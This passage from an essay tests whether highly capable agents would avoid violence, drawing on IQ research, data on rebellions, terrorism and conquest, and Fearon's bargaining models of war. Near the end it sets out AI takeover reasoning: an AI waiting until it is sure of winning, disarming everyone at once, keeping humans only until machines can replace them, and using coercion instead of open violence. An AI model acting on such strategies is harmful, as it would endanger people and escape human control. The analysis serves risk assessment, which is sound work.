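The size of the surviving link matters because controlling for a test score is not the same as controlling for intelligence. If the competence test and Raven's matrices were just two imperfect measures of one ability, they would still correlate at 0.61, and each might correlate at 0.29 with outcomes. If we then held the Raven's score constant, the competence score would still seem to have an effect of 0.18, because two noisy measures capture the ability better than one. Adding the reading test as another control would shrink this effect further. So the surviving link is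 some, but not strong, evidence that decision habits matter separately from intelligence.

Comparing age groups gives a better reason to think they are different. Older adults are worse than younger ones at applying complicated decision rules, which takes a lot of reasoning, but better at abandoning a bad investment. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest that experience teaches people to worry less about losses they can't recover.

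A later analysis, *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015), examined the 41 outcomes separately and found that 33 were less common among the half of participants who scored higher on decision-making competence. Eviction, repeated speeding tickets and quitting a job after a week were among the outcomes most closely tied to competence after adjusting for age and social class. There were some odd exceptions. For example, good decision-makers were more likely to have run up over $5,000 in credit card debt. Younger people had more bad outcomes regardless of competence, and competence was much lower among poorer people. All outcomes were self-reported, and 74% of the sample were women.

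*Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) followed 146 people who took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version at 30. Scores at the two ages were related even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, so the test seems to measure something that lasts. But parts of the youth version were very unreliable, and the study had deliberately recruited many children whose fathers had drug or alcohol problems.

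### IQ, income and work

IQ scores predict success at work and in education, but only loosely. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of long-running studies found that test scores in youth correlated at about 0.2 with later income and more than 0.5 with education. In the same year, Jay Zagorsky found that Americans with higher scores earned more but were no wealthier once he allowed for other differences between them.

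A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between intelligence and job performance at 0.51, which was long the standard estimate. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. They argued that earlier researchers had inflated the correlation by overcorrecting for range restriction, which makes correlations look too small when the people studied, such as students, have a narrow range of scores.

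Sweden has unusually good data on the highest earners, because its military used to test the cognitive ability of nearly all young men. In 2023, the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at the equivalent of an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

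The study does not show that extra intelligence stops raising earnings, though it is sometimes read that way, because it grouped men by wage and compared their ability. Testing whether ability helps requires grouping people by ability and comparing their outcomes. A brilliant man who becomes a mathematician on a modest salary lowers the average ability of top earners by not being among them, even though he might have earned a lot at a bank. In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris compared outcomes by ability, using four British and American studies with more than 48,000 participants. They found no level above which more ability was harmful, and little sign that it stopped helping.

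We can learn little from these results about an agent far outside the human range, just as we couldn't learn how generals would do against a chimpanzee by comparing them with each other. Extending the trend line doesn't help, because an IQ score describes someone's position relative to other people. Fifteen points is one standard deviation, so a score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which no test could measure.

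A pattern found among people may not hold for a superintelligence, whose ability would be outside the range studied. Water expands only slightly between 10 and 90°C, but just above 100°C it turns to steam and takes up more than a thousand times as much space. We therefore can't conclude from the Swedish plateau that a superintelligence would gain little from its extra ability, or from the lack of a harmful threshold among humans that it would gain a lot.

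### Hitler, and why rationalists don't obviously win

The Hitler example in alyssavance's 2009 post depends on how fast the Nazis rose. They started from nothing and took over a country of tens of millions in fifteen years. According to the post, no group has done anything similar through careful thought rather than skills like shouting at crowds.

Several people replied that Hitler had thought very carefully about shouting at crowds. One said he took lessons in public speaking and watched recordings of himself to improve. taw called him a very smart politician. alyssavance answered that Hitler had failed at school, been rejected twice by art school and struggled to get promoted in the army. These claims are compatible. Hitler's beliefs about race and history were absurd, but he seems to have had accurate beliefs about what would move an audience, which were the ones he needed to win power.

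Other commenters argued that Hitler's false beliefs then lost him the war. He overruled experienced officers, and he attacked Russia when, according to one commenter, his generals wanted to go through Egypt to reach Middle Eastern oil. Nazi racial laws also drove out Jewish physicists, some of whom later helped build the American atomic bomb. Another commenter said that Hitler failed at everything except harming Jews and Slavs, and even there fell well short of what he wanted, whereas Benjamin Franklin got almost everything a person could wish for. Someone else replied that a small chance of ruling the world may be worth taking for a person who wants that badly enough, even if the attempt fails.

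In the comment most relevant to violence, the commenter attributed Hitler's success to his not being nice. An agent without moral limits has more plans to choose from, and some of them will be shorter or need fewer resources. The commenter thought this could make up for irrationality. If so, Hitler's rise gives us no reassurance about an agent that has good judgement and no scruples.

But we shouldn't draw conclusions about what works from Hitler or Franklin alone, because we remember them for having succeeded. Germany in the 1920s had plenty of other angry agitators whom hardly anyone now remembers. Suppose 1,000 reckless politicians each have a 1% chance of taking power, and 50 careful ones each have a 10% chance. On average, ten reckless politicians and five careful ones will succeed. Two thirds of the winners will be reckless, so a reader of their biographies might recommend recklessness,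 although each careful politician was ten times as likely to win. This is survivorship bias, and avoiding it requires counting the failures too.

In the end, alyssavance accepted a modest summary of the post: rationality isn't sufficient for winning, and it isn't necessary if you have the right narrow skills or enough luck. This matches the experience of many people on LessWrong, who had worked hard to become more rational but were not noticeably more successful than their neighbours.

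Scott Alexander had raised this problem a few months earlier in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. He guessed that the correlation between success and the forum's more advanced techniques was closer to 0.1 than to 1, and partly blamed people's failure to do what they knew they should. A correlation of 0.1 would be very hard to notice, because someone better at these techniques than about 98% of people could expect to be more successful than only about 58%.

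In *Humans Are Not Automatically Strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon discussed an aspiring comedian who tries to improve by watching old Garfield cartoons. She argued that people rarely ask what they are trying to achieve or which methods have worked for others, and that they could learn to do so. If we said that anyone who keeps losing isn't really rational, we could no longer ask whether rationality helps people win. SingularityUtopia made the same mistake with "intelligent".

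The Pittsburgh results suggest another reason why rationalists might not seem to win. The study counted only bad outcomes, so it linked good decisions to fewer evictions and fewer debts in default. Avoiding these problems makes a person better off, but other people rarely notice.

### Countries and their test scores

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that intelligence matters much more for countries than for individuals. One extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages within a country, while one extra point in a country's average goes with about 6% higher income per person. At those rates, a ten-point gap goes with about 10% higher wages for an individual and about 79% higher income per person for a country.

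Averages give stronger correlations than individual scores because individual luck cancels out, but this wouldn't by itself make the effect of each point six times larger. Jones thinks people benefit from the abilities of those around them. More able people may save more, choose better governments and cooperate more readily, a claim that some laboratory experiments support. Small differences in skill also compound when people work together. If a product needs ten steps and each worker gets their step right 95% of the time, about 60% of the products will work, compared with about 90% if each worker is right 99% of the time.

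The national scores are much weaker evidence than the individual ones. Many come from a collection that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. It covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they estimated the others from neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a group of children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and found an average of about 82 for sub-Saharan Africa. Lynn had put it below 70, and they objected that he had left out many samples with higher scores. Jones also uses international school tests, which are more carefully run, but these cover fewer poor countries and miss children who aren't in school.

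Even perfectly accurate IQ scores would not show whether higher scores make countries richer or greater wealth raises scores. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. The usual explanations are better schooling, nutrition and health, and richer countries can afford more of all three. If a country got rid of malaria and built schools, its income and test scores would probably both rise, even if the higher scores did nothing to raise the income.

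## How often violence has paid, and how far the record carries over

Premise 2 of the argument is that violence rarely benefits those who use it. Political scientists have counted how often rebels, terrorists and invading armies got what they wanted. Their counts support the premise fairly well where the violent side was weak, and much less where it was strong.

### Armed and unarmed rebellions

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. Campaigns that relied on methods like strikes and demonstrations succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent campaigns. In a book with the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) attributed the difference mainly to the number of participants. Far more people will join a strike than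 a guerrilla band, and a large, varied crowd is harder for soldiers to attack. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns. Of the 565 that had ended by 2019, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. Success usually means that a campaign reached its goal within a year of its peak. Since 2010, the success rates have been lower, at below 34% for nonviolent campaigns and about 8% for violent ones. Chenoweth mostly blames the movements themselves, which have been smaller and have relied too much on street protests. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab puts the defeat rate for movements demanding democracy at about 90% since 2010.

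These figures describe rebels, who are usually the weaker side. The same data would show that violence often works for governments. About 61% of the violent campaigns failed completely, leaving the government in place, and the governments that beat them mostly did so with soldiers. Bahrain's government also crushed an unarmed movement in 2011 and stayed in power.

The well-known comparison between the two methods is also less reliable than it seems, because the list probably omits many failed nonviolent campaigns. A peaceful protest that police break up in an afternoon may leave hardly any trace, while historians tend to notice a failed armed uprising. Fabrice Lehoucq looked for missing South American cases and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

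*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reran the book's statistical models and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Even without that addition, the advantage of nonviolence in the fullest model, which covered 134 campaigns, was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The book had marked it as highly significant, but a footnote explained that the rating applied to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

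Chenoweth and Stephan have a partial defence. If nonviolence works by drawing crowds, a model that holds crowd size constant will leave out much of its effect. That doesn't solve the problem of campaigns missing from the data, though.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as nonviolent. Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) put campaigns that used unarmed violence, such as rioting, in a separate category and added cases from the nineteenth century. Campaigns with unarmed violence succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 48% for nonviolent campaigns and 30% for fully violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) argues that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results and that modest changes to its models remove the clear advantage of nonviolence. It adds that this isn't evidence that nonviolence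 backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

None of these disputes makes armed rebellion look like a good bet. Even in Anisin's count, seven in ten fully violent campaigns failed.

### Terrorists and protest groups

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examines the 42 stated aims of 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. The groups had fully or partly achieved only three, or 7%. Hezbollah achieved two by forcing foreign troops out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which the Sri Lankan army ended in 2009.

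Abrahms thinks attacks on civilians fail because the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy it, whatever their stated demands, and so sees no point in making concessions. He noted in openDemocracy that the only groups to achieve their aims mainly attacked military targets. If he is right, part of the failure comes from choosing the wrong targets, a mistake that a more intelligent attacker could correct.

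Abrahms's sample includes only groups still active in 2001, so it leaves out any that won and then stopped. One possible example is the French withdrawal from Algeria, which the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna mentioned to Slate (2015). Robert Pape had earlier counted six successes in eleven suicide-bombing campaigns. Abrahms replied that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, and that Pape had counted small concessions, such as Israel's release of a Hamas leader from prison, as victories.

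Fortna found that rebel groups in civil wars that avoided terrorism won about 20% of the time, while those that used it did worse. But Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, studied monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010 and found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get negotiations and gained more concessions. Both could be right, because terrorism may get a group into negotiations without getting it what it ultimately wants.

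The sociologist William Gamson found that violence often succeeded on a smaller scale. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that challenged the authorities or their employers between 1800 and 1945. Six of the eight groups that used violence won new benefits for the people they represented, compared with about half of those not involved in violence. None of the seven groups that were attacked and did not fight back won any benefits.

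Eight groups is a very small sample. Gamson also thought that groups turned to violence when they were confident and growing, so the violence may have been partly a result of success. But his study is still a reason to be careful about generalising from rebels and terrorists to other groups. A union that fights strikebreakers only has to make a strike more expensive for the employer than a pay rise, which is easier than defeating a state, as rebels must.

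### Does conquest pay?

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that a modern state could no longer enrich itself by conquest. Wealth had come to depend on credit and trade, and an invader who seized it would ruin both. If German soldiers emptied the Bank of England, the panic would bring down German banks too. If Germany instead annexed a province and respected its laws, the inhabitants would keep their farms and factories, and Germans would be no richer. Angell claimed only that war would be unprofitable, though people often remember him as having said it was impossible.

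Peter Liberman tested Angell's claim that conquest does not pay in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), using cases such as Germany's occupation of western Europe in the Second World War and Japan's rule over Korea and Taiwan. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial economy. Angell had overlooked that an occupier could leave the factories running and demand payment from the country. A modern state already has tax offices, banks and railways that an occupier can use, and its people have a lot to lose by resisting. In a typical year of the occupation, France's payments to Germany came to about a third of French output.

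Germany lost the war, partly because its conquests had united several other great powers against it, so Liberman's evidence doesn't show that the war benefited Germany overall. Angell was therefore closer to the truth about starting a world war than about occupying France. An attacker that faced no other great powers would avoid this cause of defeat.

More recent work by Dan Altman suggests that conquest has changed more than it has disappeared. He counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state seized land from another, but only 13 when a public threat made a state hand land over. Since 1945, attackers have more often taken small places with few people or no garrison and hoped the owner would not fight.

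Governments that seized territory have sometimes been wrong to expect they could keep it. Argentina lost the Falklands within eleven weeks of seizing them in 1982, and Iraq lost Kuwait within seven months. But India has kept Goa since 1961, and China still holds the islands it took from South Vietnam in 1974. The outcome seems to depend on whether anyone strong enough to reverse the seizure is willing to fight over it.

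The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are much harder to reconcile with premise 2. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca with 168 men. Atahualpa had thousands of attendants with him and an army camped nearby. The Spaniards, who had horses, steel weapons and a few guns, killed thousands of people in one evening and took Atahualpa prisoner. Atahualpa had a room filled with treasure as a ransom, including about six tons of gold, but the Spaniards kept it and executed him.

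Better equipment explains only part of this. Tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Cortés, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war. But it takes intelligence to find out who hates your enemy and recruit them.

We also remember these expeditions because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. Even so, the winners gained so much that an expedition could have been worth the risk even if the odds of success were fairly low, at least to someone who didn't care about the people already living there. Rival Spaniards, who had the same weapons as Pizarro, murdered him in 1541.

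### The weak choose violence more often

Groups don't choose their methods at random, so these success rates aren't a good guide to what works. *Accounting for numbers* (Dahl, Gates and colleagues, 2021) argues that movements tend to choose peaceful protest when they can draw large crowds and violence when they can't. A group too small to hold a general strike can still plant bombs. The Greek terrorist group 17 November had about 20 active members, and by one estimate it reduced foreign investment and tourism revenue by about 12%.

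Suppose popular movements would succeed 60% of the time with peaceful protest and 40% with violence, while unpopular ones would succeed 10% of the time with peaceful protest and 20% with violence. If each movement uses the method that works better for it, researchers will record a success rate of 60% for nonviolence and 20% for violence. An unpopular movement that gave up violence because of those figures would cut its chance of success from 20% to 10%.

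This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) reports that campaigns by excluded ethnic groups succeeded less often than those by privileged ones, but minorities still did better without violence than with it. Ethnic exclusion is only one kind of weakness, though, and a tiny group with an unpopular cause may have no peaceful method that works.

Strength also matters among groups that do fight. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) found in *Does Warfare Matter?* that governments tend to win irregular wars, in which lightly armed rebels avoid open battle. Rebels win more often in conventional wars, which they can fight only if they have something like an army.

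Strong states may get what they want without fighting, so a count of wars can miss their successes. In March 1939, Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed his country over to Germany that night, and German troops marched in almost unopposed. By the definitions used here, this was coercion with very little violence. Judging by Altman's count, open threats seem to win territory rarely, but the count can't include countries that gave way before anyone made a public threat.

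### Are more intelligent people less violent?

People with higher IQ scores commit less crime on average, though the correlation is weak, usually around −0.2. The largest study of violent crime, by Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012), used military test scores and court records for about 700,000 Swedish men. They found a correlation of −0.19 between test scores and convictions for violence. It barely changed when they controlled for childhood social class, but weakened to −0.10 when they compared full brothers. Something brothers share, such as genes or upbringing, therefore seems to explain part of the link, but brothers with higher scores were still less likely to have a conviction.

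The link between lower IQ and offending probably isn't mainly due to clever offenders avoiding detection. In New Zealand, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared delinquents known to the police with others who had only admitted their offences to researchers, and the two groups had similar IQ scores. However, James Oleson surveyed 465 adults with very high IQ scores, and they reported more offending than a comparison group. His participants were volunteers and may have been unusual in other ways.

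The link with convictions supports premise 2. Many violent crimes are fights or other impulsive acts that gain the attacker little, so people who reason well and control themselves have good reason to avoid them.

But court records mostly leave out violence by governments. In 1945 and 1946, the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. Their average was about 128, and Göring scored 138. The scores show that highly intelligent people can organise violence on an enormous scale, but not that intelligence made these men violent, since a large state rarely puts unintelligent people in charge of its ministries.

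### Cooperation when the game continues

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested cooperation more directly. They grouped people by their scores on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used in the Pittsburgh study, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player earns more in any single round by cheating, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner.

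The groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. The high scorers were better at continuing to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated, instead of taking a small immediate gain and losing the partner's trust.

In another version, the chance of another round was only 50%, so players could expect one more round on average instead of three, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Intelligence also made much less difference in games that had no conflict between a quick gain and a later loss. The high scorers cooperated more when cooperation was worth more, so they don't seem to have been kinder than the others.

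This result is encouraging about highly capable agents that expect to meet their partners again. But each player could punish the other equally, and the rules didn't allow anyone to take the partner's money and end the game. We can't tell from the experiment whether high scorers would turn down that option if they had it.

### Did better reasoning reduce violence?

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over centuries and that reasoning helped to reduce it. Homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. He argues that as people learned to read and think abstractly, they became better at seeing other people's point of view and began to treat violence as a problem to solve, a process he calls the "escalator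 of reason". He cites rising IQ scores as part of his evidence. He also credits stronger states and trade with reducing violence.

The statistical objections mainly concern war. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so a long quiet period may just be luck. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued that the decades since 1945 are too few to show a change in the risk of war. Aaron Clauset (2018) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. These objections don't apply to the fall in European homicide, because murders are frequent enough to show a trend.

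However, the dates don't fit the reasoning explanation very well. Much of the fall in European homicide came before mass schooling. IQ scores rose during the first half of the twentieth century, which included both world wars. They also rose in the United States between 1960 and 1980, while the murder rate doubled. Better reasoning may have helped reduce violence in the long run, but other things clearly mattered more in some of these periods.

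Several changes could explain the decline in violence. Richer people have more to lose in a fight, and countries that trade may lose customers by going to war. Young men commit a large share of violent crime, so ageing populations should be more peaceful. States also took over punishing murderers, which had often been left to the victim's relatives. Most of these changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But if police and trade caused most of the decline, people became more peaceful largely because their circumstances changed, and an agent in different circumstances might not become more peaceful. Better reasoning also produced nuclear weapons, which may have prevented a third world war but would make one far worse.

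### What the human record assumes

The human record comes from agents of roughly equal strength. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Everybody has to sleep, and a dictator needs guards who could turn on him. A far stronger agent would not be vulnerable in this way if its advantage covered everything that matters in a fight. But an AI system that could outplan any general would still be vulnerable if it ran in one building and people controlled the power switch.

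Police are the main reason that attacking a neighbour is a bad idea, as in alyssavance's example. They would deter an AI system only if they could find out what it was doing and stop it, or get help from something that could. The crime studies all took place in countries with working police forces, so they provide little evidence about an agent that the police can't catch.

Retaliation would still matter to a far stronger agent if its attack might fail or leave someone able to hit back. The Peace Science Digest reports that 68% of violent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 suffered mass killings, compared with 23% of nonviolent ones. Cortés lost hundreds of men fleeing the Aztec capital in 1520 and recovered only because his allies took him in. An AI system whose first attack failed might not get a second chance, so it would have good reason to wait until it was confident of winning. If it could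 disarm everyone at once, the threat of retaliation would mostly disappear.

People also depend on each other's work. Germany could collect money from France only while French workers kept producing, so it had a reason to tax them instead of killing them. A superintelligence would presumably also need people at first, to run power stations and make computer chips, and it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines could do those jobs. This dependence protects workers from slaughter but not from coercion, as the French case shows.

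## When near-equals prefer a deal, and why they still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so whoever wins, the two sides together end up with less. Both could have done better by agreeing beforehand on something close to the outcome that fighting would have produced. This is the best theoretical reason to expect highly capable agents to avoid violence, and it holds even if they are completely selfish. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) put this argument into a short model and then asked why wars happen anyway.

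### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B have to divide a pot worth 1, which might be land, money or computing power. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. Both sides know *p* and *d*, and each wants the largest share it can get on average.

1. A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, so it accepts any share of at least *p*(1 − *d*).
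2. B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from fighting, so it insists on keeping at least that much.
3. B therefore accepts any share for A up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
4. Subtracting A's minimum from B's maximum leaves 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − *p*(1 − *d*), which equals *d*.

Any division between these two limits gives both sides more than they would get from fighting. The width of this bargaining range is always *d*, the fraction that war would destroy, however strong or weak A is. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both.

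Fearon's version subtracts a separate cost from each side instead of destroying part of the pot, but the result is much the same. In his example, two players can split $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting would leave each with an average of $30, so both prefer any split that gives each more than that.

The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. Someone who would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain may turn down every deal in the range. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he thinks Hitler may have been. Most people dislike large risks, and this widens the range because a deal also spares them the gamble.

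The prize also has to be divisible. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold. Fearon argues that the sides can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. But if two countries toss a coin for a holy city, the loser can still attack, so they need a way to make the loser keep its word. Powell (2006) concludes that fights over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, in which a deal would be better for both sides but one side can't be trusted to keep it.

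Fearon also treats each side as a single agent that bears the losses from its own wars. A king who sends others to fight may personally lose very little, so his *d* may be close to zero. If both rulers are in that position, the range almost disappears, even though war is a disaster for their subjects.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

The model doesn't guarantee a fair deal. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.64–0.84. If each side currently holds half the pot, A would expect 0.64 from a war, which is more than it has, so B should believe A's threat to attack. If A can make one final offer, it can demand nearly 0.84, and B will give in because it expects only 0.16 from fighting. A gains about 0.34 by coercing B without violence, as Hitler coerced Hácha in 1939.

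At even odds, the same threat would be empty, since A would be giving up 0.5 for a war worth 0.4. With *d* at 0.2, each ten-point increase in A's chance of winning raises both ends of the range by 0.08, so being stronger gets A a better deal even if it never fights. An agent that hates war therefore still has a reason to arm itself.

The model supports premise 2 strongly if the premise is only about violence, and much less if it also covers coercion. An agent that knows fighting is wasteful can still use the other side's knowledge of that to extract concessions.

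### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, but B puts A's chance at 0.4. War would still destroy a fifth of the pot. A thinks fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and won't accept less. B thinks its chance is 0.6, so it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and will offer A at most 0.52. No offer satisfies both, so they fight.

This is an information failure, and it requires a fairly large disagreement, because A's estimate has to exceed B's by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 here. If war would destroy half the pot, even two sides that were each certain of victory could settle for half each. Very destructive weapons therefore make this kind of war less likely, but they also make it much worse if it happens.

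Better reasoning should help two sides agree about their relative strength, at least if they have the same evidence. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, one of them must know something the other doesn't, and each should treat the other's confidence as evidence. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in the middle of a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the enemy wouldn't back down. He suggested that mistakes in reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. More intelligent agents would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

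But some disagreements do come from secrets. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even if his side attacked at once. The Japanese had better spies and knew how much their army had improved, but they couldn't simply tell the Russians. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Japan attacked and won the war.

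Talk is also a poor guide to how willing someone is to fight. If a threatening speech gets a better deal, a state that would never fight has as much reason to make it as one that would. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The Germans had expected bluster from St Petersburg, and the warning did little to change their minds. A government can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but that may start the war it hoped to prevent.

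An agent may also risk war deliberately. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and they agree that each would win a war half the time. A war would set A back by 0.1. B is either tough, and would lose 0.05 from a war, or soft, and would lose 0.3. A doesn't know which, but thinks there is a 70% chance that B is soft. If A offers 0.45, even a tough B will accept, and A keeps 0.55. If A offers only 0.2, a soft B will accept and leave A with 0.8, but a tough B will fight, which leaves A with 0.4 on average. The low offer is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 to A on average. Since this is more than 0.55, A can rationally choose the low offer despite the 30% risk of war.

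A mediator could prevent that war by proposing an even split, since both sides agree about the odds and would prefer half to a fight. But *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) explains that no method of negotiation can guarantee peace if one side's military strength is secret. Suppose a strong B would win 80% of the time and a weak B only 20%, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong. A strong B won't accept less than 0.7. If negotiations always ended peacefully, a weak B could get the same terms by claiming to be strong. That would leave A with at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.52 it can expect from attacking immediately.

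Some risk of war therefore has to remain, because otherwise a weak B would always bluff. According to Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the chance of war in this example can't fall below about 18%, even if both sides reason perfectly and can sign an unbreakable treaty.

Better information about B's army would remove the problem, and a more intelligent A might get it by spying. But a more intelligent B might also be better at hiding its weaknesses, so greater ability on both sides may not leave fewer secrets. Even weapons inspectors who can count B's missiles can't easily learn its plans.

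Secrets don't make war certain, since states with many of them are at peace most of the time. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, even someone who understands the causes of war very well will often fail to predict the next one.

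### Fighting before the other side gets stronger

Two sides can have complete information and still fight. Suppose A and B share a new pot of 1 in each of ten periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 in the first period but will be 0.9 from the second period on, and both sides know this. The winner of a war controls every remaining pot, but the war destroys a fifth of each.

If B fights in the first period, it has an even chance of winning ten pots worth 0.8 each, so it expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.0. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole first pot, worth 1. From then on, A has a 0.9 chance of winning a fight and can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a period from fighting, so it will let B keep no more than 0.28 a period, or 2.52 over the remaining nine. B therefore gets at most 1 + 2.52 = 3.52 by waiting, so it fights.

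| What B gets | First period | Each later period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Wait, on the best terms A would keep to | 1 | 0.28 | 3.52 |
| Split every pot equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

An equal split would be better for both sides, since A also expects only 4.0 from fighting at the start. A would gladly promise it. But once A's chance has risen to 0.9, A can get 0.72 a period by fighting instead of 0.5 by keeping the promise. B can work this out in advance, so it can't rely on the promise. B fights because it expects to be pushed into a bad peace, and Fearon stresses that it needn't fear an attack to do so.

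Accurate foresight causes this war. If B had wrongly expected the odds to stay even, it would have accepted half the pot in the first period and then had to give in to A's demands in the other nine. B would have been worse off, ending up with at most 3.02, but nobody would have died.

Patience makes the problem worse. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth today. The example uses a discount factor of 1. With a factor of 0.85, fighting at once is worth about 2.14 to B and waiting is worth up to 2.22, so B could accept a deal. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that if power is going to shift and both sides are patient enough, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace. A longer expected future helped intelligent players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma experiments because each could punish the other later, but in this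 model the loser of a war can't punish anyone.

War becomes unavoidable only if the shift is both large and sudden. If A's chance rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in nine equal steps, B would never need to fight, because A could always give B enough in the current period to make up for the next small loss. A single jump to 0.8 would also leave room for a deal, since B could get up to 4.24 by waiting.

Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to come back.

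An advantage to striking first can also make peace harder to keep. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the model, suppose that either side would win 70% of the time by attacking first, and that war destroys a fifth of the pot. Each side then needs at least 0.56 of the pot to be content with peace, and those shares add up to more than the whole. The threat of later retaliation, the usual way to sustain cooperation, fails here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to cause a war between states, since states generally survive a first strike. He thinks it is more dangerous when combined with other problems, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

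### Could humans and AI systems strike a deal?

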